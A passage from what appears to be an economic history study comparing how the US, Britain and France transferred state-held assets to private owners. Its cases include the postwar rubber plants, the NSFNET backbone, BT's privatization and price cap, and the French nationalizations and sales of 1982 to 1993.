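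The bidding that set those prices involved little competition. Solo (1959) reviewed the bids in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee. Of the plants that made the main general-purpose rubber and received bids, all but one drew bids only from the company or companies that had run them for the government. The exception was a plant in Los Angeles, where a Shell subsidiary outbid the operator. Only Standard Oil and its affiliates bid for the plants that made butyl, another type of rubber. The eight plants that made butadiene, a raw material for rubber, attracted more interest, mostly from chemical companies, but seven went to bidders connected with their wartime operation.

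Operators had several advantages over other bidders. They had trained staff, and the tire companies among them bought most of the rubber. Butadiene plants depended on the refineries next door, which the oil companies owned. The government had also let contractors build their own patented processes into its plants, and before the sale the contractors announced that they would charge a new owner for using them. Standard Oil alone listed 163 patents on butyl rubber. The commission circulated these claims to bidders but declined to say which were valid.

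Solo argued that the government could have resolved the patent problems while it owned the industry, but chose not to. He did not think the operators' advantages fully explained why they never bid against one another, and he would not rule out collusion, though he had no direct evidence of it. He pointed to Canada, which had turned its rubber plant into a state company, Polymer Corporation, with an independent board. Polymer ended its operating contracts by 1951, made a profit and paid dividends to the Treasury. A government that owns an operating company like this can sell shares gradually to people who know nothing about making rubber.

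Each sale contract gave the government a claim on the plant's capacity for ten years, and the buyer had 180 days to restart production if the government asked. Solo thought the clause weak, because a buyer could get more time if it lacked labor or materials, and both would be scarce in a war. When the commission closed in 1956, an executive order published by the Office of the Federal Register gave responsibility for administering the clause to other parts of the government.

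### NSFNET

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, stopped paying for the network it had built once other suppliers could carry the traffic, rather than selling it. The network, NSFNET, linked supercomputer centers and universities from 1986. Regional networks connected the campuses to a fast central network, the backbone. From 1987 Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, managed the backbone for the NSF. MCI supplied the lines, and IBM supplied the software and the routers, the machines that direct traffic. Their 1988 version joined 13 sites at 1.5 megabits per second, and in 1991 they raised its speed to 45.

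The NSF allowed traffic on the NSFNET backbone only in support of research and education. A legal database such as Lexis could therefore use it to serve law students but not the lawyers at Apple. Kesan and Shah write in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* that the NSF understood the rule would encourage companies to build their own networks for everything else. Several regional networks produced commercial offshoots. In 1991 some of these companies linked their networks at a shared connection point, the Commercial Internet Exchange, so that customers of one could reach customers of another.

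By then Merit, IBM and MCI had entered the business themselves. In 1990 they created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run the backbone as their subcontractor. On September 10, an NSF official agreed in a letter that ANS could attach commercial users. The partners announced the new company a week later, but neither they nor the NSF disclosed the permission. In May 1991 ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell commercial access over the same lines that carried the NSF's traffic. No rival could sell access to NSFNET. The agreement became public only after a competitor asked to see it.

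ANS also protected its position by refusing to join the Commercial Internet Exchange on the standard terms. William Schrader, who ran the rival network PSI, compared the arrangement to "giving a federal park to K-mart," and in March 1992 he and other critics complained at a congressional hearing. The NSF's inspector general later found that officials had not documented their reasons for the decision or put it through review. The inspector general did not object to commercial use itself, since a larger network could also benefit researchers. ANS connected to the exchange provisionally in June 1992, and Congress relaxed the rule on commercial traffic that year.

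The NSF redesigned the network instead of handing the backbone to ANS. An early draft of the plan drew more than 240 pages of comments from industry, many from firms worried that a few companies would get everything. Under the final 1993 plan, regional networks would buy service from competing commercial backbones, which would exchange traffic at public connection points. In February 1994 the NSF chose Sprint, MFS, Ameritech and Pacific Bell to run four of these points, in or near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. MCI won a contract for a separate high-speed network for researchers. The regional networks all missed the October 1994 deadline for switching to commercial backbones but moved over the next six months, and the NSF shut down the old backbone on April 30, 1995.

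Demand made the handover much easier. In its call for proposals, the NSF reported that users, connected networks and traffic were all still increasing. Politicians of both parties had also expected a private network from the start. But the market was less competitive than the NSF had hoped. Kesan and Shah found that a few large backbone companies soon dominated it because the NSF had set no terms on which big networks must connect with small ones.

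### Names and numbers

The government kept a role in the internet after the backbone closed. Every network needs the same list of top-level domains, such as .com, and no two networks can use the same numerical address. Federal contractors coordinated both the list and the addresses. One of them, Network Solutions, had a monopoly on registering the most popular names. A buyer paid $3.9 million for the company in 1995, and Kesan and Shah report that its market value later reached $21 billion.

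In 1998 the Commerce Department decided to pass coordination of the domain name system to a new nonprofit corporation, which became the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The department expected its oversight to end by September 30, 2000, but it lasted sixteen years longer. ICANN did the work under a federal contract, and the department had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains.

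This oversight cost the government almost nothing, so officials had no budgetary reason to give it up. They also could not rely on competition, as the NSF had with the backbone, because the system depends on everyone using one list. Many Americans also worried that other governments would take over the role. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its oversight if the internet's users and engineers produced a plan that did not put governments in charge. For a time, Congress barred the department from spending money on the handover, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block the handover, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016. The department still kept a separate agreement that let it limit the wholesale price of .com names.

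### GPS and Landsat

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and has kept it, but it no longer limits the system's accuracy for civilians. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan's administration promised civilians free use of the system. But the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 meters. Other federal agencies soon began broadcasting corrections that undid much of the effect. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and errors fell to roughly a tenth of their former size.

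At first the military could have turned the degradation back on. In 2007 the Defense Department said it would buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made this reversal much harder to undo. The US Space Force runs the system today. Private companies have built large businesses on the signal, but none controls it.

The US government handed Landsat, a series of satellites that photograph the earth's land surface, to a private operator and later took it back. NASA launched the first satellite in 1972. In 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialize the program, and the next year the government chose EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes and RCA, to operate the satellites and sell the images. The government also promised to help pay for two new satellites, then delayed the funding. EOSAT raised the price of an image to around $4,000, more than many researchers could afford.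 Federal agencies remained among its largest customers. In 1989 the program came so close to running out of public money that the government told EOSAT to prepare to switch off the satellites.

A state-backed French system had been competing for the same buyers since 1986, and American commanders learned in the 1991 Gulf War how useful satellite images were. In 1992 Congress repealed the 1984 law and returned the program to public management. EOSAT and its successor kept rights over the two working satellites until 2001, so the reversal took nine years to complete. The government made the images free in 2008. Within a few years users were downloading thousands a day, compared with about 53 a day bought in the best year of sales.

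### Why some transfers worked

The table compares these cases on four conditions that might explain the different outcomes.

| Asset | Paying customers | Rival suppliers | Separable from the state's other work | Military need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and metal plants | Yes, after conversion | Some | Yes | Came and went | Sold, some subject to recall |
| Ordnance plants | Only the military | Few | Yes | Constant | Mostly kept |
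| Rubber plants | Yes | Few bidders | Yes, but tied to operators' refineries and patents | High until 1953 | Sold in 1955 |
| NSFNET backbone | Yes, fast growing | Yes | Yes, after a redesign | Slight | Closed in 1995 |
| Internet names and numbers | Yes | None for the master list | Yes, by contract | Slight | Oversight ended in 2016 |
| GPS | Users pay nothing | None at first | No | Constant | Military still runs it |
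| Landsat | Too few | One, with state backing | Yes | Rose after 1991 | Returned in 1992 |

Paying customers come closest to being necessary for the state to leave. Landsat could be separated from the rest of the government fairly easily, but sales never covered the cost of the next satellite, so its private operator still depended on Congress. Rival suppliers seem to affect who benefits more than whether the state can leave. The rubber plants passed to private owners with hardly any competition, and most of the gains went to companies that already had some control over the plants.

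Military need did not usually prevent a sale, but it often delayed one or left the government with a right of recall. GPS was an exception because the same satellites serve soldiers and civilians, so there was no separate civilian part to sell. Seven well-known cases cannot establish a rule. It is also easier to see that there were plenty of customers once a sale has succeeded.

Governments also created some of these conditions. The NSF kept commercial traffic off its backbone, which encouraged rival networks, and then redesigned its network around them. The rubber program let each contractor become the only plausible buyer of the plant it ran. Cain and Neumann thought the government should pursue aims such as helping small business during the mobilization for war rather than in the sales afterwards, although they warned that doing so during mobilization would cost substantially more.

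## British privatization from 1979 to 1997

The United States sold most of its war plants within a few years of the war, but British governments had run the electricity industry for 42 years and the telephone network for 72 when they began to sell them. As with the war plants, no former owners still had a claim by 1979, because the Labour government had compensated the owners it displaced after 1945 with government bonds, according to Tax Research UK's *Labour's nationalisations in the 1940s increased the national debt* (2022).

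Pollitt (1999) reports in *A survey of the liberalisation of public enterprises in the UK* that state industries accounted for 10 percent of British output and 8 percent of jobs in 1979. By 1992 both shares had fallen to 3 percent, and by 1997 the share of jobs was below 2 percent. Sales account for only part of the decline. State industries employed 1,849,000 people in mid-1979 and 798,000 in mid-1988. In the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Labour Statistics* (1988), Major, then a Treasury minister, attributed about 580,000 of the fall to privatization. Most of the other 470,000 jobs presumably disappeared while the state still owned the firms.

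### How selling became thinkable

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election on a manifesto that promised to sell only aerospace, shipbuilding and shares in a freight company. In 1978 the economist Stephen Littlechild cut a chapter on privatization from a book about options for a Conservative government, because he feared it would stop people taking the book seriously. John Wakeham, a former minister, recalled this for *The Privatisation of British Telecom*, a case study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Nigel Lawson, Thatcher's chancellor from 1983, maintained that ministers had intended widespread sales from the start and had kept quiet about it to avoid frightening voters.

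Ministers changed their minds about privatization first and officials followed, but voters had not demanded the sales. In polls that Pollitt cites, 56 percent thought it a bad idea to sell British Telecom (BT), 57 percent said the same of gas, and 72 percent said the same of electricity and water.

A shortage of money only partly explains the privatizations. The previous Labour government sold shares in the oil company BP to relieve its budget, but it also nationalized aerospace and shipbuilding, as Parker (2004) points out in *The UK's Privatisation Experiment*. Hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a telephone line from BT, and any money the company borrowed to connect them counted as government borrowing. Officials tried to design a bond that would let BT raise money without adding to that total. The Treasury was not convinced that investors would bear any real risk, and Lawson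 recalled that the failure of such schemes persuaded officials to support a sale.

### Turning British Telecom into a company

In 1981 Parliament separated BT from the Post Office and let ministers license competitors. Mercury, the first competitor, began the next year. BT was still a public corporation, with no shares to sell. The government therefore set up an ordinary limited company, British Telecommunications plc, in April 1984 and transferred the business to it on August 6, according to *British Telecom and Its Privatisation*, a short history from the company's archives.

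The Telecommunications Act 1984 also abolished BT's exclusive right to run telephone systems, so the company needed a licence like any other operator. Under its licence, BT had to serve the whole country, keep the emergency number running and limit its price increases. A new regulator, the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel), enforced the licence under a single director general, Bryan Carsberg. He could propose changes to the licence. If BT objected, the decision went to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a competition authority.

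Thatcher would have preferred to break BT up, but its accounts were so poor that producing separate figures for the parts would have delayed the sale by years. BT's managers also opposed a breakup, and the government needed their help. Ministers then promised that for seven years only BT and Mercury would run long-distance fixed lines. They meant to protect Mercury while it built a network, but the promise also protected BT.

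### The price cap

American regulators usually limited a utility's profit to a fair return on its capital, so a company could earn more by adding capital but gained little by cutting costs. In a 1983 report to the government, Littlechild proposed limiting prices instead. Each year BT could raise the average price of a basket of services by no more than retail price inflation (RPI) minus a fixed number, X. If X was 3, a basket that cost £100 could rise to £102 when inflation was 5 percent, but had to fall to £99 when inflation was 2 percent.

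The cap rewards a company for cutting costs faster than X. Suppose there is no inflation and BT sells the same services every year, starting with revenue of 100 and costs of 90. With X at 3, its revenue falls to 85.9 after five years, and its profit depends on how quickly it has cut costs.

| Yearly cut in costs | Costs after five years | Profit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 85.6 | 0.3 |
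| 3 percent | 77.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 percent | 66.1 | 19.8 |

The company keeps the extra profit until the next review, when the regulator can raise X and pass the savings on to customers. X is hard to choose because the company knows its own costs better than the regulator does. A working party that included BT could not agree on a number, and Carsberg recalled that BT had obscured the facts. The trade secretary imposed a figure of 3. Once Carsberg saw how much waste BT could cut, X rose to 4.5 in 1989 and 7.5 in 1993.

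Littlechild described regulation as "holding the fort until competition comes", which he expected to take a few years. The price cap on BT's domestic calls was still in force fifteen years later, and by then governments had extended the method to gas, airports, water, electricity and rail. Regulators also added service standards and penalties to fill gaps in the rules. In 1987, for instance, 23 percent of public payphones were out of order, because BT had to provide them but no rule required them to work. John Redwood, who had advised Thatcher and wanted the controls to be temporary, complains in *Privatisation* that officials gradually complicated a simple formula.

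### Small shareholders and golden shares

The government offered 50.2 percent of BT in November 1984, just enough to move the company out of the public sector. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, lists 3,012 million shares at £1.30 each, gross receipts of £3,855 million and selling costs of about £176 million. Buyers paid 50 pence at first and the rest in installments. Investors applied for more than three times as many shares as were available. By Parker's figures, anyone who sold at the end of the first day made about 35 percent. The government sold most of its remaining shares in 1991 and 1993, for about £5 billion each time.

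Critics said the state had sold too cheaply. Lawson replied that raising as much money as possible had never been the main aim. He wanted millions of people to own shares because they would then be unlikely to vote for a party that planned to renationalize the company. BT also offered free shares to its employees, whose unions opposed the sale, and about 96 percent of those eligible became shareholders. Wide share ownership was a weaker safeguard against renationalization than it looked, since about 500,000 of the 2.2 million original shareholders had left the register within six months.

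Section 65 of the UK Parliament's *Telecommunications Act 1984* also required the minister to set a ceiling on the state's remaining stake in BT once the company was no longer wholly state-owned.

The government kept a golden share in many of these companies, a special share that let it veto certain decisions whatever its financial stake. After December 1985, the golden share was its only holding in the telecommunications company Cable and Wireless, according to Cable & Wireless Communications' *Share capital history*. The golden share in BAA, the airport operator sold in 1987, required the company to get a minister's consent before winding itself up or disposing of an airport. BAA's articles of association also barred anyone from holding more than 15 percent of the voting shares, which prevented a takeover.

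On May 13, 2003, the European Court of Justice ruled that BAA's arrangements broke European Union rules on the free movement of capital. The British government had expressly declined to argue that the public interest justified the arrangements, so the court did not consider that argument. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that the ruling could end golden shares in 24 other British companies. Later that year, the government indicated that it would give up its BAA share. However, a summary by Davies described a challenge to golden shares in defense companies such as Rolls-Royce as unlikely.

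The BAA veto therefore lasted 16 years after the state sold its ownership, until a court outside the country ended it. A golden share costs the treasury nothing to keep, much like the American government's oversight of internet names. The court's power over the share depended on Britain's membership of the European Union, which ended in 2020.

### Gas, water and electricity

BT's sale persuaded ministers that they could sell other monopolies. The table shows the money raised from share sales up to November 1994 (Hansard, 1994), excluding debt that the companies repaid to the government.

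| Industry | Year of first sale | Proceeds from shares, £ billion |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 1984 | 14.7 |
| British Gas | 1986 | 5.6 |
| Ten water and sewerage companies | 1989 | 5.1 |
| Twelve regional electricity companies | 1990 | 5.2 |
| National Power and PowerGen, about 60 percent of each | 1991 | 2.2 |
| Two Scottish electricity companies | 1991 | 2.9 |

Parker's yearly figures for all privatizations add up to about £69 billion between April 1979 and March 1997.

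The government sold British Gas as a single company because breaking it up first would have delayed the sale by three years. The company's chairman had opposed privatization until it became clear that the company would keep its monopoly. Regulators then spent a decade dismantling that monopoly. The company's share of the industrial gas market fell from 91 percent in 1991 to 29 percent in 1996, and in 1997 it split its pipelines from its supply business.

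Before selling the electricity industry, the government divided the Central Electricity Generating Board, which had generated and transmitted all public electricity in England and Wales, and set up a wholesale market. But two companies, National Power and PowerGen, got nearly all the plants that set the market price. *Electricity liberalisation in Britain* (Newbery 2004) found that such duopolies supported rising profit margins and attracted more new power stations than England needed. The regulator had to cap the two companies' bids for a time and press them to sell plants.

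### Whether the firms improved

Stephen Martin and David Parker compared the performance of 11 companies before and after privatization, using labor productivity, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs together), value added and profit. They compared years under state ownership with the run-up to the sale, the years just after it, the recession of 1990 to 1992 and the recovery. By Pollitt's count, performance rose in 82 of the comparisons and fell in 77. Profits usually rose, but productivity growth did not consistently improve.

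Jonathan Haskel and Stefan Szymanski used regressions to separate the possible causes of productivity growth at 12 state firms from 1972 to 1988. Productivity grew faster where a firm had a smaller share of its market. A change of owner had a significant effect only at British Airways and BAA.

Social cost-benefit studies compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened under continued state ownership, then add up the gains and losses for everyone affected. Newbery and Pollitt (1997), in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB*, applied this method to the Central Electricity Generating Board. The benefits came from more efficient power stations, a switch away from nuclear power and lower emissions. The costs came from the restructuring itself, more expensive imports of French electricity and gas-fired plants that companies built too early. Their central estimate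 was a permanent 5 percent reduction in costs. Most of the gain went to the producers, and about a quarter of it left the country, according to a summary of their findings for the World Bank, *The Restructuring and Privatization of the U.K. Electricity Supply*.

A similar study by Ingo Vogelsang and colleagues found that BT's privatization was worth about £10 billion, of which consumers received £4.15 billion, shareholders £3.7 billion and the government £2.25 billion. Much of this estimated gain depends on the assumption that the Treasury would have kept a state-owned BT short of money to invest.

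Florio's *The Great Divestiture* gave a less favorable assessment of the British program as a whole. An earlier version, which Parker summarizes, allowed for changes in technology and input prices and found that privatization had no noticeable effect on trends in productivity, employment or prices. Taxpayers lost about £14 billion because the government sold the firms too cheaply, and shareholders gained the same amount. Consumers got a permanent discount worth less than £1,000 each. Florio concluded that the sales had mostly moved wealth between groups, probably toward richer people.

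International evidence looks more favorable. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reviewed studies of privatization and concluded that it "works" in most settings, meaning that firms become more efficient and more profitable. But profit is a poor measure for a utility, because a private monopoly can raise profits by charging more.

### Ownership, competition and regulation

These studies disagree partly because so much changed at once. BT got private owners, a competitor, a regulator and digital exchanges within about a decade. Its charges fell by 48 percent after inflation between 1984 and 1999, but nobody can say how much of that reduction a state-owned BT with the same technology would have achieved.

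The estimated effect of privatization also depends on whether it is measured from the announcement or the sale. British Airways cut its staff by 30 percent between 1979 and 1986, while the state still owned it. Suppose a sale is announced four years ahead, and the firm's productivity rises from 100 to 130 before the sale and to 143 in the four years after. Measured from the sale, growth has slowed from 30 percent to 10 percent, but measured from the announcement, privatization would appear to have raised productivity by 43 percent. Lawson believed that the prospect of a sale had caused such improvements, but governments may also have improved the firms for other reasons and then found them easier to sell.

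Comparisons with other countries help rule out technology and fuel prices as causes. Mary O'Mahony compared the electricity, gas and water industries of several countries. German workers in these industries produced about twice as much per hour as British ones in 1979, 56 percent more in 1989 and 3 percent more in 1995. Britain was catching up before it sold its electricity and water companies.

BT had private owners from 1984 but little competition until the government ended the duopoly in 1991. This gap provides the best evidence on how private ownership affected the company. Labor productivity growth slowed after the sale, then rose to about 15 percent a year in the early to mid-1990s as competition increased and the price cap tightened. This suggests that private ownership did little by itself. Parker agrees but adds that competition might never have come without privatization. In the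 early 1980s, the government had invited new companies into gas and electricity while keeping the state monopolies, but few of the entrants succeeded.

### How far the sales count against the ratchet

For the ratchet thesis, the efficiency of the firms matters less than the state's decision to sell them. The government began selling British Aerospace, electricity and telephones within a single decade, though the state had owned British Aerospace for only four years and the other two for far longer. One would expect this pattern if a change in governing ideas ended state control. It is hard to reconcile with the view that control becomes steadily harder to end the longer it lasts.

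Britain did not privatize telephones, gas and electricity until more than thirty years after the postwar emergency had passed. Conservatives governed for about 17 of the years between 1951 and 1979 but left these industries in state hands. A party group had studied denationalization before Edward Heath became prime minister in 1970, but his program did not include it.

The state also kept much of its authority over the firms. By the late 1990s, six regulatory offices, which together cost about £60 million a year to run, decided what most utilities could charge. This resembles the regulation of American railroads after 1920, although British ministers had controlled these industries before the sales, so the regulators partly replaced an older and less formal power. Regulation of telecommunications loosened somewhat as competition grew, and Oftel stopped capping the price of international calls.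 Similar loosening is unlikely for local water pipes and power lines, which have no competitors.

Privatization was also hard to reverse. Labour had opposed every major utility sale, but when it returned to power in 1997 it kept the companies private and imposed a £5.2 billion windfall tax on them instead. It dropped a plan to buy back the railway tracks because of the cost. In the earlier model's terms, the sales had raised S, the cost of starting state control, because a government would now have to pay market prices to millions of shareholders.

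Most of the industries sold had become state property through peacetime legislation, so their sale is only indirect evidence about emergency controls. The Conservatives were determined to privatize but could not sell everything. In November 1994, with a small majority and a divided party, they gave up their plan to privatize the Post Office, partly because their rural MPs feared village branches would close.

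## French nationalization in 1982 and the sales from 1986

The French state nationalized Saint-Gobain, a maker of glass and building materials, in February 1982 and sold it before the end of 1986, whereas British governments held their telephone and electricity industries for decades before selling them. Neither French decision was a response to war or another emergency. The left had included nationalization in its joint program in 1972 and won the elections of 1981. Ministers told Parliament that they needed the firms to fight the economic crisis and unemployment, but they used an ordinary law to take them over. The government that sold the firms came to power through an ordinary election.

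### What Parliament took and what it paid

Besides Saint-Gobain, Parliament nationalized four industrial groups: Pechiney (aluminum), Rhône-Poulenc (chemicals), Thomson (electronics) and the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, or CGE (electrical equipment). It also took the financial holding companies Paribas and Suez and nearly forty banks. It exempted small banks and, to avoid possible disputes abroad, foreign-controlled ones.

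Opposition members challenged the first version of the law, passed in December 1981, before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel). France's 1789 Declaration of Rights lets the state take property only for public necessity and only after fair payment. In *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982), the Council accepted Parliament's view that the takeovers were necessary because it saw no obvious error in that view, but it rejected the payment.

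For listed companies, half of the payment depended on the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter on net assets and a quarter on ten times average profit. The council objected that the old share prices took no account of later inflation, and that the figures for assets and profits left out subsidiaries. Suppose two companies would each be valued at 100 on all three measures if subsidiaries were counted, but one holds half its assets and earns half its profits through subsidiaries, while the other has none. The first company's owners would get only 75, because its asset and profit figures would each fall to 50, while the second company's owners would get 100. Shareholders would also have lost their dividends for 1981.

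The government wrote a new formula that took each company's best monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, added the dividend paid in 1980, and raised the total by 14 percent for inflation. A share with a best price of 150 francs and a dividend of 10 would bring its owner 182.40 francs. Michel Charzat, who presented the bill to the lower house, estimated that compensation for listed companies would rise by 6.3 billion francs to 35.1 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982). By that estimate, the ruling raised the price by about 22 percent. It delayed the takeovers by less than a month, because the government used a procedure that passes a bill unless deputies vote the government out.

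Shareholders received bonds instead of cash and kept no claim on the firms. The state would repay the bonds in fifteen yearly installments, drawing lots to decide which to repay first, but holders who didn't want to wait could sell them at once.

Opponents wanted to reverse the nationalization law before anyone could know how the firms would perform. *Proposition de loi tendant à abroger la loi de nationalisation* (Lombard, 1982) proposed repealing it a week after it was enacted, but the bill could not pass while the left controlled the lower house.

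### Four years of state ownership

Some of the firms were in poor condition when the state took them over. According to a report from the 1982–83 session of the Sénat, the upper house, Pechiney lost 1.8 billion francs in 1981, not counting another 1.5 billion on the transfer of its special steels business to the state-controlled steelmaker Sacilor. Rhône-Poulenc had cut its workforce by almost a fifth since 1977. The report attributed part of Pechiney's trouble to an earlier nationalization, in which the postwar government took the power stations where the company generated its own cheap electricity. Pechiney then had to buy power at the state company's price.

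*Rapport sur le projet de loi de privatisation* (Belot, 1993) estimated that the state's capital payments to all state companies averaged 15 billion francs a year from 1981 to 1988 and exceeded 34 billion in 1986. A defender of nationalization told the Assemblée nationale in the 1985–86 session that the state had left managers free to run the firms and had provided funds that no private shareholder could have provided.

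Saint-Gobain's history gives this some support. *How did Saint-Gobain's European deindustrialisation finance the group's global industrial ambitions (1978-1991)?* (2023) treats 1978 to 1986 as a single period, in which the company cut back industry in Europe and moved into computing and services. That strategy began four years before the takeover and continued until 1986, when the company started to refocus on industry.

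### The sales program of 1986

The right won the parliamentary election of March 1986. A law of July 2 required the government to transfer 65 companies in 28 groups to private owners by March 1, 1991. The government planned to set the sale rules by ordinance, but President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign it. Ministers then put the same text through Parliament. The upper house adopted the final version on July 31, and the law is dated August 6. A simple majority was enough to start the sales because Mitterrand could not veto the law.

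In June 1986 the Constitutional Council had also ruled that the state could not sell public companies to private buyers for less than they were worth. The ruling protected taxpayers from underpayment, as the Council had protected shareholders in 1982.

The August law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux modalités d'application des privatisations* (1986), put this into practice through a seven-member privatization commission. The commission valued each company from its share price, assets, profits, subsidiaries and prospects, and published the result. The economy minister then set the price but could not go below the commission's figure, a limit British ministers did not have when they priced British Telecom. For five years after leaving the commission, members could not work for a company that had bought from the state.

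Saint-Gobain went on sale in November 1986. Former shareholders who had kept the 1982 bonds could use them at market price to pay for up to half of any purchase, but had no priority over other buyers. About 1.5 million individuals bought shares, as did half of the eligible current and former employees. Saint-Gobain's *Universal Registration Document 2021* dates the privatization to December 22, 1986, less than five years after the nationalization law. The state kept no golden share.

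Paribas followed in January 1987 and attracted 3.8 million individual buyers. By January 1988 the government had sold 13 of the 28 groups.

### Choosing the new owners

Ministers feared that a company with millions of small shareholders would be easy to take over, so in most of the sales they reserved a block of shares for a group of investors they chose, known as a stable shareholder group or "hard core."

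The minister advertised the block of shares and gave candidates a month to apply. Each had to explain its links with the company, its reasons for buying and its view of the company's future. The minister chose among them after hearing the commission's advice, and those chosen paid more than the public did. They usually had to keep all their shares for three months and 80 percent of them for two years. For another three years they needed the approval of the company's board to sell, and the board could propose a different buyer.

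The table uses figures from Fosset (1989), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi modifiant la loi n° 86-912*, and sale dates from Belot.

| Company | Sale | Share of capital set aside | Members of the group | Premium over the public price | Share price in May 1989 (public offer price = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Gobain | November 1986 | None | – | – | 191 |
| Paribas | January 1987 | 18.2% | 17 | 2.5% | 119 |
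| CGE | May 1987 | None | – | – | 143 |
| Havas | May 1987 | 20% | 6 | 8% | 177 |
| Société Générale | June 1987 | 20% | 19 | 5% | 117 |
| Crédit Commercial de France | June 1987 | 30% | 9 | 4% | 187 |
| Suez | October 1987 | 28% | 23 | 5% | 97 |
| Matra | January 1988 | 22% | 7 | 10% | 288 |

A premium of a few percent was a low price for a place among the owners who would probably control the company. The minister chose 75 investors across all the sales, including five insurers that each belonged to three groups of owners. The state still held a large stake in four of the five, so it had sold part of some firms to businesses it controlled or influenced.

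In 1988 these links gave the state a way to regain influence over companies it had sold. According to Fosset, Société Générale was the only privatized company to face a hostile attempt to buy a large stake, and public bodies had started the attempt. Fosset was not a neutral source, having signed the 1981 challenge to the nationalizations, but a 1989 Sénat inquiry also traced how public bodies came to hold shares in the sold companies, including through the stable groups.

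The government also kept golden shares in Havas and Matra, and in two companies it still owned, the oil company Elf and the computer maker Bull. These shares let the minister approve or reject any holding above 10 percent. They became ordinary shares after five years, whereas the British golden share in BAA had no time limit.

### The halt and the resumption

The stock market crash of October 1987 interrupted the program. Mitterrand then won reelection in 1988 on a promise of neither privatization nor nationalization, which the French called the "ni-ni." The July 1986 law had ordered the groups sold by March 1, 1991, but it set no penalty for missing the deadline, so the list lapsed with more than half of them unsold.

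The new government did not take back the companies already sold. In July 1989 Parliament passed a law that released the stable groups from their commitments and temporarily required the minister's approval for stakes above 10 percent in privatized companies. Fosset saw this as an attempt to restore state influence. In practice the law led to seven decisions, all tacit approvals, and stopped applying at the end of 1992.

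State companies meanwhile needed capital and foreign partners. According to a 1990 Sénat report, state ownership was blocking their international alliances. European rules also restricted what the state could do as a shareholder. From 1991 the state took more from its companies in dividends than it gave them in new capital. It also began to sell minority stakes despite the promise, including 26.7 percent of the oil company Total. Four such sales raised almost 15 billion francs, and much of the money went to employment measures.

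The right returned to power in 1993 and passed a new privatization law in July. Its bill listed 21 companies worth an estimated 400 billion francs in total, 12 of them left over from 1986, and this time set no deadline for selling them. The commission gained a veto over the minister's choice of buyers in sales outside the market, which addressed one of the main complaints about the stable groups. But the bill also let the state keep some control for longer after a sale. It removed the five-year limit on golden shares and allowed the government to use them to appoint directors and block sales of assets.

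Ministers had a budgetary reason to sell quickly, which is consistent with the earlier model. They planned to raise 40 billion francs from sales in 1993, including 14 billion to fill a gap in the existing budget. They borrowed the full 40 billion in advance because the sales would take too long.

Counts of public employees are misleading for these years. State companies employed 1.86 million people at the end of 1985, 1.36 million at the end of 1988 and 1.76 million at the end of 1991. The number rose after 1988 mostly because the government's postal and telephone services, with 450,000 workers, became state companies.

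### What the state gained or lost

Belot put the cost of the 1982 nationalizations at nearly 45 billion francs and the proceeds of the sales from 1986 to 1988 at 84 billion. The two figures cover different companies, so the 39 billion difference between them does not measure the state's profit. The proceeds include the sale of Société Générale, which the state had owned since 1945. They leave out Pechiney, Rhône-Poulenc and Thomson, which the state had bought in 1982 and still held. Fosset's total for the sales was lower, at about 70 billion, because it excluded the television channel TF1 and the central body of the bank Crédit Agricole.

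The state had also paid interest on the compensation bonds, collected dividends and put roughly 120 billion francs into its companies between 1981 and 1988. Much of that 120 billion went to companies it never sold or had owned long before 1982. Paris share prices also rose by almost half in 1986, a gain the old shareholders would have made had they kept their shares. The state may well have sold the 1982 companies for more than it paid their owners, but these totals do not show whether it recovered the money it had added.

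About two-thirds of the proceeds went toward the public debt, including 9.2 billion francs for the two funds that were paying off the 1982 compensation bonds. Nearly all the rest went into companies the state still owned.

*L'impact des privatisations sur la performance des entreprises françaises* found that privatization improved firms' profitability, productivity, investment and financing in its sample between 1986 and 2004. This finding needs some caution because governments chose which companies to sell and when, and a company that has just recovered with public money is both easier to sell and likely to report better results afterward.

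### What made a quick return possible

Keeping the companies intact did the most to make quick sales possible. Parliament had transferred their shares to the state but left the companies under ordinary company law. *La dimension sociale des nationalisations de 1982* notes that the nationalizations ruled out any special legal status that would have cut the firms off from the rest of the economy. The government could therefore sell Saint-Gobain's shares eight months after the election, whereas British ministers had needed more than three years to turn a branch of the Post Office into a company they could sell. Staying intact did not guarantee a quick sale, however. Pechiney, Rhône-Poulenc and Thomson were also intact, and none had been sold when the program stopped.

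Recent private ownership seems to have mattered less. Société Générale had been state-owned for more than forty years, yet it was privatized only seven months after Saint-Gobain. Pechiney, nationalized in 1982, had still not been sold in 1993. The former owners had been compensated in bonds and had no priority in the sales, so they did not drive the return to private ownership as the American railroad owners had.

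A liquid stock market helped, although the companies on the Paris market were worth only 16 percent of national output in 1987. The government created much of the demand by guaranteeing small orders, giving free shares to buyers who kept theirs, and offering discounts to employees. The program still depended heavily on investors, as the crash showed when Suez shares fell at one point to two-thirds of their offer price. Market conditions affected the timing of sales more than the decision to make them. By May 1989 most of the privatized companies were trading above their offer prices, yet the government still sold no company outright, and in 1993 it resumed sales in a much weaker market than that of 1986.

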